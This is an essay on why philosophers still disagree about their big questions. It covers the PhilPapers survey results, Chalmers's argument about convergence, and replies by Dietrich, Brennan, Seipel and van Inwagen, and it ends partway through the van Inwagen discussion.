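# Persistent disagreement in philosophy and what it shows about the limits of argument

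## How much philosophers disagree

Philosophers have argued for centuries about questions such as whether people have free will, how the mind relates to the body, and whether there is a God, and the main answers all still have able defenders. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that people do act freely but could not if earlier causes determined everything they do, and a smaller group denies that anyone acts freely. Physicalists hold that mental life is wholly physical, and their opponents deny it. Most defenders of these positions know the opposing arguments well and remain unpersuaded.

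*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that academic philosophy has embraced a scientific model of inquiry and greatly increased its output, yet shows no convergence on its big questions. The paper raises the worry that this makes the enterprise somewhat absurd. The lack of convergence also has practical relevance for designers of AI debate, a method of supervising AI that depends on argument tending to favour the truth. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge, often human, decides who won.

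For most of philosophy's history, people had only impressions of how much philosophers disagree. Two large surveys, from 2009 and 2020, now provide figures.

### Measuring agreement

Two definitions from David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) help make the question precise. The big questions of a field at a given time are the ones its members would then count as big questions. Chalmers gives no official list, but he expects that any philosopher could name about ten and that the lists would overlap a good deal. Collective convergence on an answer is the increase in the whole community's agreement on that answer over a period.

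Chalmers looks for convergence on the questions that were big at the start of the period. Using today's big questions would skew the result, since questions stay big largely because philosophers disagree about them, and any settled a century ago would no longer be on the list. He also distinguishes collective convergence from convergence to the truth, which requires that the answer be correct as well. Philosophers can agree on a wrong answer, and counting how many agree will not reveal the mistake.

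For the degree of agreement itself, Chalmers suggests Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from content analysis, where researchers need to know how consistently several people classify the same material. The formula is

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Here Do is the actual disagreement, summed over all pairs of respondents and all questions, and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha equals 1 when nobody disagrees and 0 when people disagree exactly as often as expected by chance. It also weights each disagreement by the distance between the two answers, which helps when some questions have two options and others have four. Chalmers leaves open which measure is best, but thinks the purpose calls for a variant that tracks agreement with one particular answer.

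A simpler score, for questions with two options, shows how such measures behave. Suppose that a share p of a large group holds one answer and the rest hold the other. Two people picked at random then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If everyone answered by tossing a coin, they would disagree half the time. Putting these two quantities in the places of Do and De gives

agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)/½ = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

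If a share p of respondents hold the majority view, the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p). This equals (2p − 1)², the square of the majority's lead over the minority, so modest majorities score low. An even split scores 0, a 60% majority 0.04, 70% 0.16, 80% 0.36 and 99% 0.96. Support of 80% would be a landslide in an election, but on this measure it is only about a third of the way from an even split to unanimity. The coin toss is a simplification, because Krippendorff estimates chance disagreement from the answers that people actually gave.

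### The two PhilPapers surveys

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first survey in November 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. They sent thirty questions to the members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. Their paper *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers in this group replied, or 47%. Another 2,295 people outside the group, many of them graduate students, also responded, but the figures below exclude them.

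Each question offered two to four options. Respondents could "accept" an option, "lean toward" it, or say that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, that another view was right, or that they did not know the issue well enough. The published percentages combine those who accept a view with those who lean toward it, so they show which view respondents favor but not how firmly.

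In the 2009 survey, only one view on any of the thirty questions had more than 80% support, namely that there is an external world and we can know about it. Three more had over 70%: that some knowledge is a priori (independent of experience), that there is no God, and that science describes a real world. Another three had over 60%. On the remaining 23 questions, the leading view had less than 60%. Chalmers later used these results to argue that the big questions remain unsettled.

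The follow-up ran in October and November 2020. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions. The target population had grown to 7,685 people, so the response rate was 23%. Everyone received 40 main questions, including the original 30. The other 60 were often more specialised. Each went to a randomly chosen sixth of the respondents, who could answer more if they liked.

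Comparing the 2020 totals directly with those of 2009 would be misleading because the 2020 survey covered a broader population, its new form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, and its totals omitted people who skipped a question or were unfamiliar with the issue. For a fair comparison, Bourget and Chalmers used a narrower group of 100 departments, chosen by criteria much like those of 2009. Of the 2,407 philosophers in this group, 648 (27%) took part. Bourget and Chalmers then counted only respondents who endorsed exactly one option, and put the skipped and "unfamiliar" replies under "other", as in 2009.

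The table gives the results for seven questions, some of which need explanation. Sceptics doubt that we can know about the external world, and idealists hold that it depends on minds. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral facts. In normative ethics, consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character that the acts express. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has placed $1,000 in an open box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take just the closed box. Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so tend to end up rich. Others would take both, because the money is already in place and their choice cannot change it.

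| Question | Answers, in order | 2009 (%) | 2020, comparable departments (%) | 2020, all respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | non-sceptical realism / scepticism / idealism / other | 82 / 5 / 4 / 9 | 83 / 4 / 4 / 9 | 80 / 5 / 7 / 10 |
| God | atheism / theism / other | 73 / 15 / 13 | 74 / 13 / 13 | 67 / 19 / 14 |
| Free will | compatibilism / libertarianism / no free will / other | 59 / 14 / 12 / 15 | 63 / 13 / 10 / 14 | 59 / 19 / 11 / 11 |
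| Mind | physicalism / non-physicalism / other | 57 / 27 / 16 | 57 / 26 / 17 | 52 / 32 / 16 |
| Meta-ethics | moral realism / anti-realism / other | 56 / 28 / 16 | 60 / 26 / 14 | 62 / 26 / 12 |
| Normative ethics | deontology / consequentialism / virtue ethics / other | 26 / 24 / 18 / 32 | 23 / 21 / 18 / 38 | 32 / 31 / 37 / 18 |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes / one box / other | 31 / 21 / 47 | 31 / 20 / 49 | 39 / 31 / 30 |

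Respondents could give more than one answer in the last column, so some entries add up to more than 100. The wider profession divides more evenly on God and the mind than the leading departments do. The figures for Newcomb's problem differ in the last column mainly because of how answers were counted, since about 40% of the 2020 respondents skipped the problem or did not know it.

### Whether agreement rose

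In the comparable departments, six of the seven leading answers in the table gained a little or held steady relative to their rivals. The two-option agreement score, calculated from unrounded figures and excluding "other", rose from 0.44 to 0.51 on God, from 0.12 to 0.14 on the mind, from 0.12 to 0.16 on moral realism, and from 0.04 to 0.05 on Newcomb's problem. Compatibilism gained almost four points. Respondents remained split three ways on normative ethics, and more of them than before declined to pick a single theory.

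These gains are too small to mean much. Even if both groups of respondents were random samples, chance alone could move a share near 60% by about four points between surveys of this size. The seven questions also give a more favourable picture than the wider set. The score can be calculated for the 21 two-option questions among the thirty that both surveys share. It rose on nine and fell on twelve, and the average barely changed, from 0.174 to 0.177. By this measure, philosophers in the leading departments agreed with one another about as little in 2020 as in 2009.

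Answers to individual questions did shift. Bourget and Chalmers measured the "swing" for each view by taking the share of respondents who endorsed it, subtracting the average share across all the options for that question, and comparing the results for the two years. The largest swing was 7.5 points against invariantism, the view that the standard for counting as "knowing" something is the same in every conversation. Contextualism, the rival view that the standard varies with the speaker's situation, gained 5.1 points. Opinion also swung 6.7 points toward non-classical logic, and a little over four points each toward a priori knowledge and the Humean view that natural laws only summarise regularities in what happens.

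A swing toward a view can occur mainly because its rival lost support. Classical logic fell from 51.6% to 39.8% between the surveys, while non-classical logic rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the support that classical logic lost went to "other". Some swings favoured the majority view, as with compatibilism, and others a minority view, as with Humean laws. On two questions, the more popular view changed. Philosophers leaned toward objective aesthetic value in 2009 but very slightly toward subjective value in 2020, and opinion also reversed on whether moral judgement motivates by itself.

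Among philosophers who took both surveys, most net swings were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers read this as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. This support is limited, because the net swing would also be small if many people changed their minds in opposite directions. Where the leading departments moved more than these individuals did, the view that gained was often popular with younger philosophers, so part of the change over the eleven years came from newcomers.

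### Who disagrees with whom

The 2020 figures offer little evidence that experts on a question are closer to consensus than philosophers working outside their field. Again leaving out the "other" answers, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, against 17% of everyone else. The specialists were slightly less united (a score of about 0.31, against 0.44).

On other questions, expertise seems to increase agreement in some cases and reduce it in others. Decision theorists agree far more about Newcomb's problem than other philosophers do, with only 23% choosing to take one box, compared with 46% of non-specialists. Philosophers of mind favour physicalism slightly more than the rest of the profession (67% against 61%), and three-quarters of specialists in aesthetics think aesthetic value is objective, while other philosophers are almost equally divided. But logicians are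 more divided than others about whether classical logic is correct (54% say it is, against 73%), and philosophers of science are less united than others behind scientific realism.

It is also unclear whether expertise affects specialists' views. People who already believe in God may be more inclined to take up the philosophy of religion, or studying its arguments may persuade people that God exists, or both. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data cannot separate these possibilities, and that there would be a case for giving specialists' views extra weight only where the specialists formed them after studying the subject.

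Philosophers do not fall into two or three large parties either, though some answers go together. Theists are more likely to reject physicalism (the correlation between theism and physicalism is −0.52) and to believe in libertarian free will (0.45). *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reported that a few underlying components predicted much of the variation in the 2009 answers. The effect looked weaker in 2020, when the list of questions was longer. The two strongest components accounted for 12.3% and 8.8% of the variation, and even the best set of ten answers explained only about 12% of the variation in the others. Such results depend heavily on which questions a survey includes. Still, a philosopher's view on God is a rather weak guide to their views on most other things.

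Philosophers are poor judges of how much they disagree. Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked participants to predict the results. For many questions, the average estimate was off by 20 points or more. The target group guessed that opinion on laws of nature was split 50 to 50, when the actual split was about 70 to 30. Bourget and Chalmers report that in sixteen of the thirty cases, respondents picked the right majority but underestimated its size, and in three more they expected a close result where there was a clear one. So the profession is somewhat less divided than its members believed. This is a reason to distrust anecdotal claims about how much philosophers disagree, though the actual results still fall far short of consensus.

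Most philosophers don't see their disagreements as a sign that someone is irrational. Of the philosophers who answered a 2020 survey question on the topic, 70% held that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% denied it.

### What the surveys can and cannot measure

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers noted, but had not yet checked, that their respondents might be younger than the target group, more analytic in training, more often metaphysicians or epistemologists, or more sympathetic to the editors' own views. For the 2020 survey, they compared respondents with a database of the whole target population. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, and historians of philosophy and women were under-represented by about a quarter.

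They then reweighted the answers to match the population by specialism and gender. Few results moved by more than three points. The largest change was in the share who say true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45%. On most of the questions in the table, reweighting slightly lowered support for the leading view. Non-sceptical realism went from 78.6% to 75.2%, atheism from 66.4% to 64.9%, and physicalism from 50.4% to 48.5%. The unweighted figures therefore overstate agreement a little. Reweighting cannot correct for bias on a trait the database doesn't record, such as a dislike of multiple-choice questions about philosophy. Since the response rate in the leading departments dropped from 47% to 27%, some of the apparent movement between the surveys may also reflect a change in who replied.

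The limited range of philosophers surveyed is a more serious restriction. Thomistica's *What do philosophers believe?* quotes Bourget and Chalmers on the first survey's strong bias toward "analytic or Anglocentric philosophy", the style dominant in English-speaking departments, and suggests that a title limited to analytic philosophers would have been better. The second survey covered more countries, but only included philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English. Four in five respondents described themselves as analytic, and more than half worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers again included no questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions, because they could not find any that fitted the format and would be familiar to enough of the target group. The narrow sample probably makes philosophy look more united than it is, since people who have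 similar training and read the same journals ought to agree more than philosophers worldwide do.

In some places, however, the survey's fixed options make philosophers look more divided than they are. On normative ethics, 15% of the 2020 respondents gave a combined answer, and support for virtue ethics is 37% with such answers included and 25% without them. Some of the apparent three-way disagreement therefore comes from people who think more than one theory is partly right. Philosophers also spend much of their time asking whether a question is well put, and a form with two options and an "other" has no room for that work.

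The wording and order of questions also affect the answers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Among respondents who chose an option, 89.2% of those who saw this case first would divert the trolley, compared with 77.5% of those who had already considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The drop came mainly from people who had refused to push him. The order of the two questions alone produced this gap of nearly twelve points, which is larger than any change between 2009 and 2020. The trolley case may well be unusual, because Bourget and Chalmers checked 9,900 ordered pairs of questions and found only one other order effect of similar statistical strength, which they had not predicted.

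Eleven years is also a short time in a subject whose disputes last for centuries. Chalmers notes that measuring convergence on the big questions of the past would require the same survey from 1909, 1809 and so on, with each generation naming its own big questions and answering those of its predecessors. No such surveys exist, and neither do the parallel surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists needed to compare philosophy with science. *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* (2024) argues that no objective measure now available, including growing agreement on correct answers, is suitable for comparing the progress of whole fields, and recommends suspending judgement on whether philosophy lags behind. That objection applies to comparisons between fields, so the surveys can still describe one profession at two dates.

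The survey results also do not establish which views are correct. If philosophy tended to converge to the truth, a 63% majority for compatibilism would be some evidence that compatibilism is true. Bourget and Chalmers considered making that claim for their survey but declined because it is unclear whether philosophy has this tendency.

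## Chalmers's argument that the big questions remain unsettled

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers considers whether philosophy has moved toward the truth over a century or two, which two surveys eleven years apart cannot show. He separates three questions: whether philosophy makes any progress (the existence question), whether it makes as much as science does (the comparison question), and why it doesn't make more (the explanation question). He thinks that philosophy obviously makes some progress, and that most writers on the subject spend their effort arguing about this point. His own argument is that philosophy makes less progress than science.

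### The thesis and its two premises

Chalmers's central thesis is that philosophy has seen no large collective convergence to the truth on its big questions. He counts convergence as large only if it matches what the hard sciences (mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology) achieved on their own big questions over the same period. He leaves out psychology and the social sciences, which have arguably converged less, and takes no position on how philosophy compares with them.

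He argues from two premises:

1. Empirical premise: philosophy has seen no large collective convergence on its big questions, whether on right answers or wrong ones.
2. Bridging premise: if that is so, philosophy has seen no large collective convergence to the truth on them either.

The bridging premise could fail because "large" is a comparison with science, even though people who have not come to agree can hardly have come to agree on the truth. Suppose that over a century, agreement on the typical big question in science rose by fifty percentage points, but agreement on the right answer rose by only five, while in philosophy agreement rose by ten points, all of it on the right answer. Philosophy would then have converged less than science overall but more on the truth. To rule this out, Chalmers needs to assume only that when scientists converge, they are at least as likely as philosophers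 to converge on something true.

The history of science gives some reason to doubt even that, since most past theories turned out to be false. Chalmers replies that the questions can be put coarsely, as choices between a few broad options. For example, physicists have repeatedly revised their account of the atom since 1900, but they still agree that matter consists of atoms. Coarse questions ought to make agreement easier for philosophers too. But the PhilPapers questions were already coarse (physicalism or non-physicalism, realism or anti-realism), and philosophers still disagreed on most of them.

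### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

The surveys support the empirical premise for the present. For the past, Chalmers compares two lists, one of which is the 23 open problems in mathematics that David Hilbert set out in 1900. By Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, he said that more than half had been solved. The count depends on what qualifies as a solution. For example, work on Hilbert's first problem, about the sizes of infinite sets, ended with a proof that the standard axioms can neither establish nor refute his hypothesis.

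The other list comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), whose questions include whether matter exists and what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. According to Chalmers, no problem in the book has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close.

The lists are not well matched, though the contrast between them is striking. Hilbert chose problems precise enough for mathematicians to recognise a solution. Russell was writing an introduction, and picked questions that philosophers had long failed to settle. The technical problems that philosophers were working on in 1912 might be a fairer comparison with Hilbert's, but many of them would not have been big questions.

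Critics can also object that science has unsettled questions of its own. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and biologists about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. Chalmers answers that these are the philosophical questions within science, so their persistence fits his thesis. Other open questions, such as how life began, are not philosophical. Chalmers concedes that science has not settled these, but thinks scientists have settled enough of their other questions to leave a clear gap between science and philosophy. He expects surveys of scientists to support this.

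A subtler objection is that scientists may agree more today because they agreed more to begin with, and may not have converged much. Chalmers doubts that this happened, because a question usually counts as big only while people disagree about it. He also favours a measure that gives extra weight to near-unanimity. In a footnote in the preprint of *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, he gives the example that a shift from 79% to 99% should count as more convergence than one from 40% to 60%. The two-option score used earlier for the surveys behaves this way, rising from 0.34 to 0.96 in the first case and staying at 0.04 in the second, where the majority and minority change places.

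### Dietrich's claim that there is no progress

Chalmers's thesis is compatible with a fair amount of progress. He thinks philosophers have moved a long way toward atheism and slightly toward physicalism. If those views are correct, he suggests, perhaps 10 to 20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

Eric Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, denies that philosophy progresses at all. He holds that it has only stayed current, by restating old problems in modern language and logic. He imagines Aristotle visiting a university today. The physics, cosmology and biology lectures astonish Aristotle so much that he faints, but in the metaphysics and ethics classes he follows the discussion at once and raises his hand to correct the professor. Dietrich also points out that physicists do not study Einstein's 1905 papers, because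 they accept the theory and can teach it with better mathematics, while philosophers still study Frege and Wittgenstein, whose theories they find important but do not generally accept as true.

One objection is that philosophers now know that slavery is wrong. Dietrich replies that activists and political leaders brought about that change while philosophers caught up, and that philosophers still disagree about why slavery is wrong. Another objection is that philosophers have powerful new concepts, such as possible worlds. Dietrich asks where to find the agreed theories that these concepts were supposed to produce.

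Both replies assume that only agreement on true theories counts as progress. On that definition, Dietrich's conclusion follows almost immediately from widespread disagreement, and much of his dispute with Chalmers is about what "progress" means. The Aristotle story also depends on which classes Aristotle attends. In a logic class he would encounter systems that, as Dietrich himself says, he could not have imagined.

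Dietrich argues, more usefully, that scientists are as stubborn as philosophers. Einstein apparently never accepted quantum mechanics, and Henri Poincaré never accepted Georg Cantor's theory of infinite numbers. A good scientific theory succeeds by convincing the next generation. If so, the difference between the fields cannot be that scientists give in to good arguments. Young scientists come to agree with one another, whereas young philosophers mostly divide again over the questions that divided their teachers.

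### Decisive arguments and deniable premises

Chalmers's explanation begins with the premises available in each field. He calls a premise a consensus premise if the community regards it as undeniable, or as deniable only by giving up a great deal, though a few outliers may still reject it. A decisive argument uses only consensus premises and consensus inferences. Both definitions are sociological, since they depend on what a community accepts and not on whether it is right. Philosophers have very few decisive arguments for strong, surprising conclusions, unlike mathematicians and scientists.

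Philosophers can use mathematical theorems and experimental results as premises, but they nearly always need a further premise to reach a philosophical conclusion. Presentism, for example, is the view that only the present exists. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now, and nothing in the theory makes one of them right. This refutes presentism only if there is no fact about the present beyond what physics contains. Presentists can reject that premise and say that a privileged present exists that no measurement detects. Chalmers counts this as one of the few cases where science bears heavily on a philosophical view, but modified versions of presentism still have serious defenders.

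Chalmers calls this general phenomenon premise deniability. Philosophers express it with the saying "one person's modus ponens is another's modus tollens." Modus ponens is reasoning from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Someone who is sure that Q is false can accept the same "if P then Q" and conclude, by modus tollens, that P is false. Philosophers often start from a conclusion they reject and look for the premise they must give up.

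Scientists can similarly protect almost any theory from an awkward result by blaming the instruments or changing a background assumption. But after enough adjustments, other scientists stop taking the theory seriously, whereas in philosophy the adjusted view usually remains respectable.

### The zombie argument

The best-known modern argument against physicalism, of which Chalmers is the leading defender, shows how this works. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person, particle for particle, that walks and talks as the person does but has no experience. Nobody in the debate thinks that zombies exist. The argument runs as follows:

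1. We can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a world, it is metaphysically possible. (There could have been such a world, even if the actual laws of nature rule it out.)
3. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not by themselves guarantee that anyone is conscious.
4. If physicalism is true, the physical facts do guarantee it.
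5. Therefore physicalism is false.

In the 2009 survey, 16% of the target group said that zombies are inconceivable, which denies step 1. These philosophers think that anyone who seems to conceive of a zombie has not thought the case through. The duplicate notices a toothache, complains about it, remembers it and dreads the dentist. They argue that a duplicate that does all this lacks nothing. The difficulty with this position is that most people feel sure the duplicate could still lack something, namely how the toothache feels.

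Another 36% said that zombies are conceivable but not metaphysically possible, and so rejected step 2. They can appeal to Saul Kripke's work on identity. Water is H2O, and on Kripke's account it could not have been anything else, but people had to discover this by investigation. Before they did, they could conceive of water without H2O, although this was impossible. Perhaps pain is a brain state in the same way, and zombies only seem possible.

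Defenders of the argument reply that the two cases differ. Someone who claims to imagine water without H2O is really imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water, and that is possible. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Many physicalists respond that we have one concept of pain from feeling it and another from studying the brain, and that this difference makes a true identity look like a coincidence. Their opponents ask whether physicalism can explain why we have such concepts, and that question is still disputed.

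The 23% who said that zombies are metaphysically possible accept what steps 1 and 2 are meant to establish. Most of them presumably reject physicalism, though one can still reject step 4 by arguing that physics describes only how matter behaves, and that matter has an inner nature which gives rise to consciousness. Non-physicalism has its own difficulty, because physicists have good evidence that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, which seems to leave no physical events for a non-physical mind to cause. Some non-physicalists consider this evidence inconclusive, and others accept that experience has no physical effects.

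The remaining 25% gave some other answer. Among those who chose one of the three options, 79% accepted step 1, that zombies are conceivable, but 61% of that group denied that zombies are possible. About seven in ten of those who chose an option therefore avoided the conclusion, but they disagreed about which step is wrong.

### More sophisticated disagreement

Exchanges like this change people's views but seldom convert anyone. Physicalists now know what they must say about conceivability, as non-physicalists do about causation. Chalmers calls the usual result sophisticated disagreement, in which philosophers replace the crude version of a position with one that avoids the objection.

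Utilitarianism, for example, holds in its simplest form that an act is right if it produces the most well-being. That seems to allow a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Few philosophers will accept this, and many think the case refutes the simple theory. But utilitarians can adopt a two-level theory, which says doctors should follow a firm rule against killing patients because people who follow such rules do more good in the long run. Critics then construct cases against that theory too. In the interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Chalmers compares the outcome to a map of Swiss cheese, with holes where particular versions of a view used to be and plenty of ground left for each side.

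The arguments that nearly everyone accepts are mostly negative. One convincing counterexample can refute a general claim, but a positive answer to a big question has to hold against every rival. The standard example is Edmund Gettier's short 1963 paper against the common view that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief is true and justified, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge. The case leaves open what knowledge is, and philosophers still disagree about that.

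Chalmers's other example, which he offers more tentatively, is David Lewis's argument about conditionals. It is tempting to think that the probability of "if A, then B" is just the probability of B given A. Lewis showed that this leads to absurdity if it holds for everyone, whatever they have learned. Any probability can be split according to whether B is true:

P(if A, then B) = P(if A, then B | B) × P(B) + P(if A, then B | not B) × P(not B)

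For someone who has learned B, the probability of B given A is 1, so on the tempting view the first factor is 1. For someone who has learned that B is false, that probability is 0, and so is the corresponding factor. The equation then reduces to P(if A, then B) = P(B). But the tempting view also equates P(if A, then B) with P(B | A), so A could never change the probability of B. This is plainly wrong for a fair die, since learning that the number is even raises the chance of a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

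Philosophers can avoid even Lewis's conclusion by holding that "if" sentences change their meaning with the speaker's evidence, or that they are neither true nor false. But most accept that Lewis refuted the simple view.

Chalmers also asked philosophers online for arguments that almost everyone in the field thinks establish their conclusions. The suggestions included the organ case against simple utilitarianism, the argument from evil against theism, and Kripke's argument that a truth can be necessary without being knowable a priori. Some of these arguments are less secure than they seem. Dietrich notes that the view of identity Kripke seemed to have refuted later came back, and that both approaches now have defenders.

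Combining several arguments for a philosophical view adds only limited support. Scientists often establish a theory through many experiments, none of which would be enough alone. But philosophers who can easily reject each argument for a view can usually reject all of them just as easily. Chalmers finds a few exceptions in which combined arguments turned philosophers against a view, such as the decline of the theory that we directly perceive mental images rather than objects.

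Prior commitments also affect whether an argument persuades. Chalmers reports that he has convinced more people that the mind can extend beyond the body, into things like notebooks and phones, than that physicalism is false. He suspects this is because few people already had a view about extended minds. An argument with a deniable premise can still persuade someone who is undecided, and philosophers often call an argument good if it can do this. Chalmers regards this as a lowered standard, and he considers the scarcity of decisive arguments the greatest disappointment of doing philosophy.

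Chalmers calls a premise deniable if respected members of the profession can reject it without losing their standing. It is no surprise, then, that arguments with deniable premises fail to produce agreement. He acknowledges that this explanation is shallow and leaves open why philosophy has so few undeniable premises that bear on its big questions.

### What disagreement does to knowledge

Chalmers thinks that a person can sometimes know a conclusion on the strength of a good argument even when equally able people reject it, so philosophers' failure to convince one another does not show that none of them knows the answers. He says he would still know that he is conscious however many philosophers denied the existence of consciousness. Syndicate's *Metaphilosophical Skepticism and its Discontents* discusses a book by János Tőzsér, who argues instead that continued disagreement defeats philosophers'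 claims to know philosophical truths. Chalmers's example is also unusually favourable to his view, because a philosopher who believes in compatibilism has nothing as immediate as her own consciousness to support her belief.

Collective knowledge is more demanding than individual knowledge. A community of experts that is seriously divided over a question does not know the answer as a community, even if some of its members do. There may be exceptions, as when everyone else defers to the members who know. Chalmers thinks it would be bold to claim collective knowledge even for the most popular answers in the 2009 survey, such as atheism, and implausible to claim it for physicalism or compatibilism. This is one reason convergence matters to him. The hard sciences have given whole communities knowledge of the answers to big questions, which philosophy has mostly not done.

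Jason Brennan, in *Scepticism about Philosophy* (2010), asks what this disagreement means for an agnostic who has not yet taken sides. The agnostic wants true answers to philosophical questions and is equally concerned to avoid false ones. Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that philosophers who already hold views may be justified in keeping them, but he concludes that the agnostic still has no good reason to take up philosophy as a way of finding the truth.

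Brennan compares the agnostic to a traveller who wants to reach São Paulo and boards a random flight out of Dallas. A few travellers will arrive, but most will land somewhere else. Philosophers are worse off than the passengers, who at least find out where they have landed. Brennan also imagines ten theories of consciousness, each held by a tenth of the profession, with one of them correct. If study leads the agnostic to adopt a theory, and she has no reason to think herself more able than the people already in the field, her chance of adopting the right one is about one in ten.

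His standard follows from counting a true belief as +1, a false one as −1 and no belief as 0. If study gives an agnostic a true belief with probability p and a false one otherwise, its expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. With ten equally likely theories, p is 0.1 and the expected value is −0.8. An agnostic who cared more about truth than error could accept worse odds, but at one in ten she would have to value gaining a true belief more than nine times as much as avoiding a false one.

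The result depends heavily on how finely one divides the options. Brennan assumes that an agnostic's chance of adopting each view equals the share of philosophers who hold it. If she starts by thinking two rival answers equally likely, her chance of ending up with the right one is 50%, however the profession divides. Brennan also considers an agnostic who thinks each view likely in proportion to its support. On the 2009 figures, without the "other" answers, her chance would be about 72% on God but only 34% on the three theories of normative ethics. So the argument is strong for detailed theories with many rivals. On a broad two-way question, it depends on whether majorities among philosophers are evidence of the truth, a claim Bourget and Chalmers declined to make for their survey.

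Brennan argues that several defences of philosophy don't give the agnostic what she wants, which is a true belief. One defence is that philosophers have refuted many theories. But eliminating a few thousand theories doesn't help much if the supply is endless, and it would give her a reason to test theories rather than to believe one. Another defence is that people with the same evidence may reasonably disagree. In that case her belief could be justified, but it might still be false.

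Critics often reply that the argument refutes itself, since it is a piece of philosophy and philosophers dispute it. Brennan answers that philosophical methods may work on the few questions his argument needs, such as what makes a method reliable. Tamás Paár (2015), in *Disagreement, Self-Refutation and the Minority Report of the Meta-Skeptics*, objects that any philosopher could claim the same exemption for a favourite theory. He adds that Brennan relies on contested views about the aim of philosophy and about how to weigh truth against error. Thomas Grundmann, in *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism Cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat*, argues that a more modest scepticism, which spares our beliefs in fundamental principles about knowledge, faces the same problem. These objections may be sound, but they offer the agnostic little encouragement, since rejecting Brennan's argument on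 the ground that philosophical reasoning is unreliable would not show her that it is reliable.

In *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, Peter Seipel questions whether it is fair to expect agreement. Peter Singer argued that we must prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, and concluded that most of us should give far more to famine relief. Critics reject the principle as too demanding, and Singer's supporters reject the intuitions behind that criticism. Thomas Aquinas reached a similar conclusion from the premise that God gave material goods to all humanity, which one could expect people within his tradition to accept. Seipel infers that argument settles disputes only among people who already share enough beliefs. A geologist could not prove continental drift to someone with no true beliefs about rocks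 or fossils, and nobody would blame the methods of geology for that failure.

This is a good defence against the charge that philosophical methods are defective. It is less useful to Brennan's agnostic, who wants to know her chances of finding the truth and doesn't care whether the methods are at fault. Seipel concedes that the agnostic might reasonably stay away from philosophy for now, and insists only that the lack of common ground need not be permanent.

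The blog post *Unreliable Philosophy?* (2012) suggests that some groups of philosophers may already be reasoning reliably from the right starting points, even though no neutral test can identify them. It also questions whether staying agnostic is better. Someone who divides her confidence among several theories can study the arguments, remove inconsistencies in her thinking and adjust her confidence. In his calculation, Brennan assumes that she ends her study by adopting one theory outright. If she waited to adopt a theory until it seemed more likely than not, she would appear to meet his standard. But Brennan points out that philosophers generally come to think their own theories likelier than their rivals', and the agnostic should expect to do the same.

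## Van Inwagen's claim that no philosophical argument would win an ideal debate

Brennan's agnostic is no more capable than the philosophers whose disagreements worry her. Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician known for his work on free will, asks whether arguments would convert agnostics who reason perfectly. In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), based on his Gifford Lectures at St Andrews, he concludes that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis would. If he is right, philosophers' arguments would not settle the big questions even if philosophers became perfectly clever, fair and patient.

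Van Inwagen distinguishes substantive theses, which say how things are, such as the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, from minor ones. A minor thesis only rules out a specific view, as does the claim that knowledge is *not* justified true belief. He accepts that philosophers may have proved some minor theses. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, questions where the boundary between the two kinds lies. Epistemologists often say that philosophers accepted the justified-true-belief account from Plato until Gettier, and overturning a view held for so long looks like a substantive result. Van Inwagen gives examples of each kind but no rule for telling them apart, so a critic who classifies theses differently may find successful arguments for substantive ones.

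### Two standards that van Inwagen rejects

By the most demanding standard, an argument succeeds only if it would convince any sane, rational person who understood it. Robert Nozick joked that philosophers need arguments so powerful that anyone who refuses the conclusion dies. Van Inwagen once thought that the case for Church's thesis met this standard. The thesis says, roughly, that a computer program could carry out any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules. Then he learned that László Kalmár, an important authority, doubted the argument and was inclined to think the thesis false. Van Inwagen was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational, so he concluded that the argument did not meet the standard.

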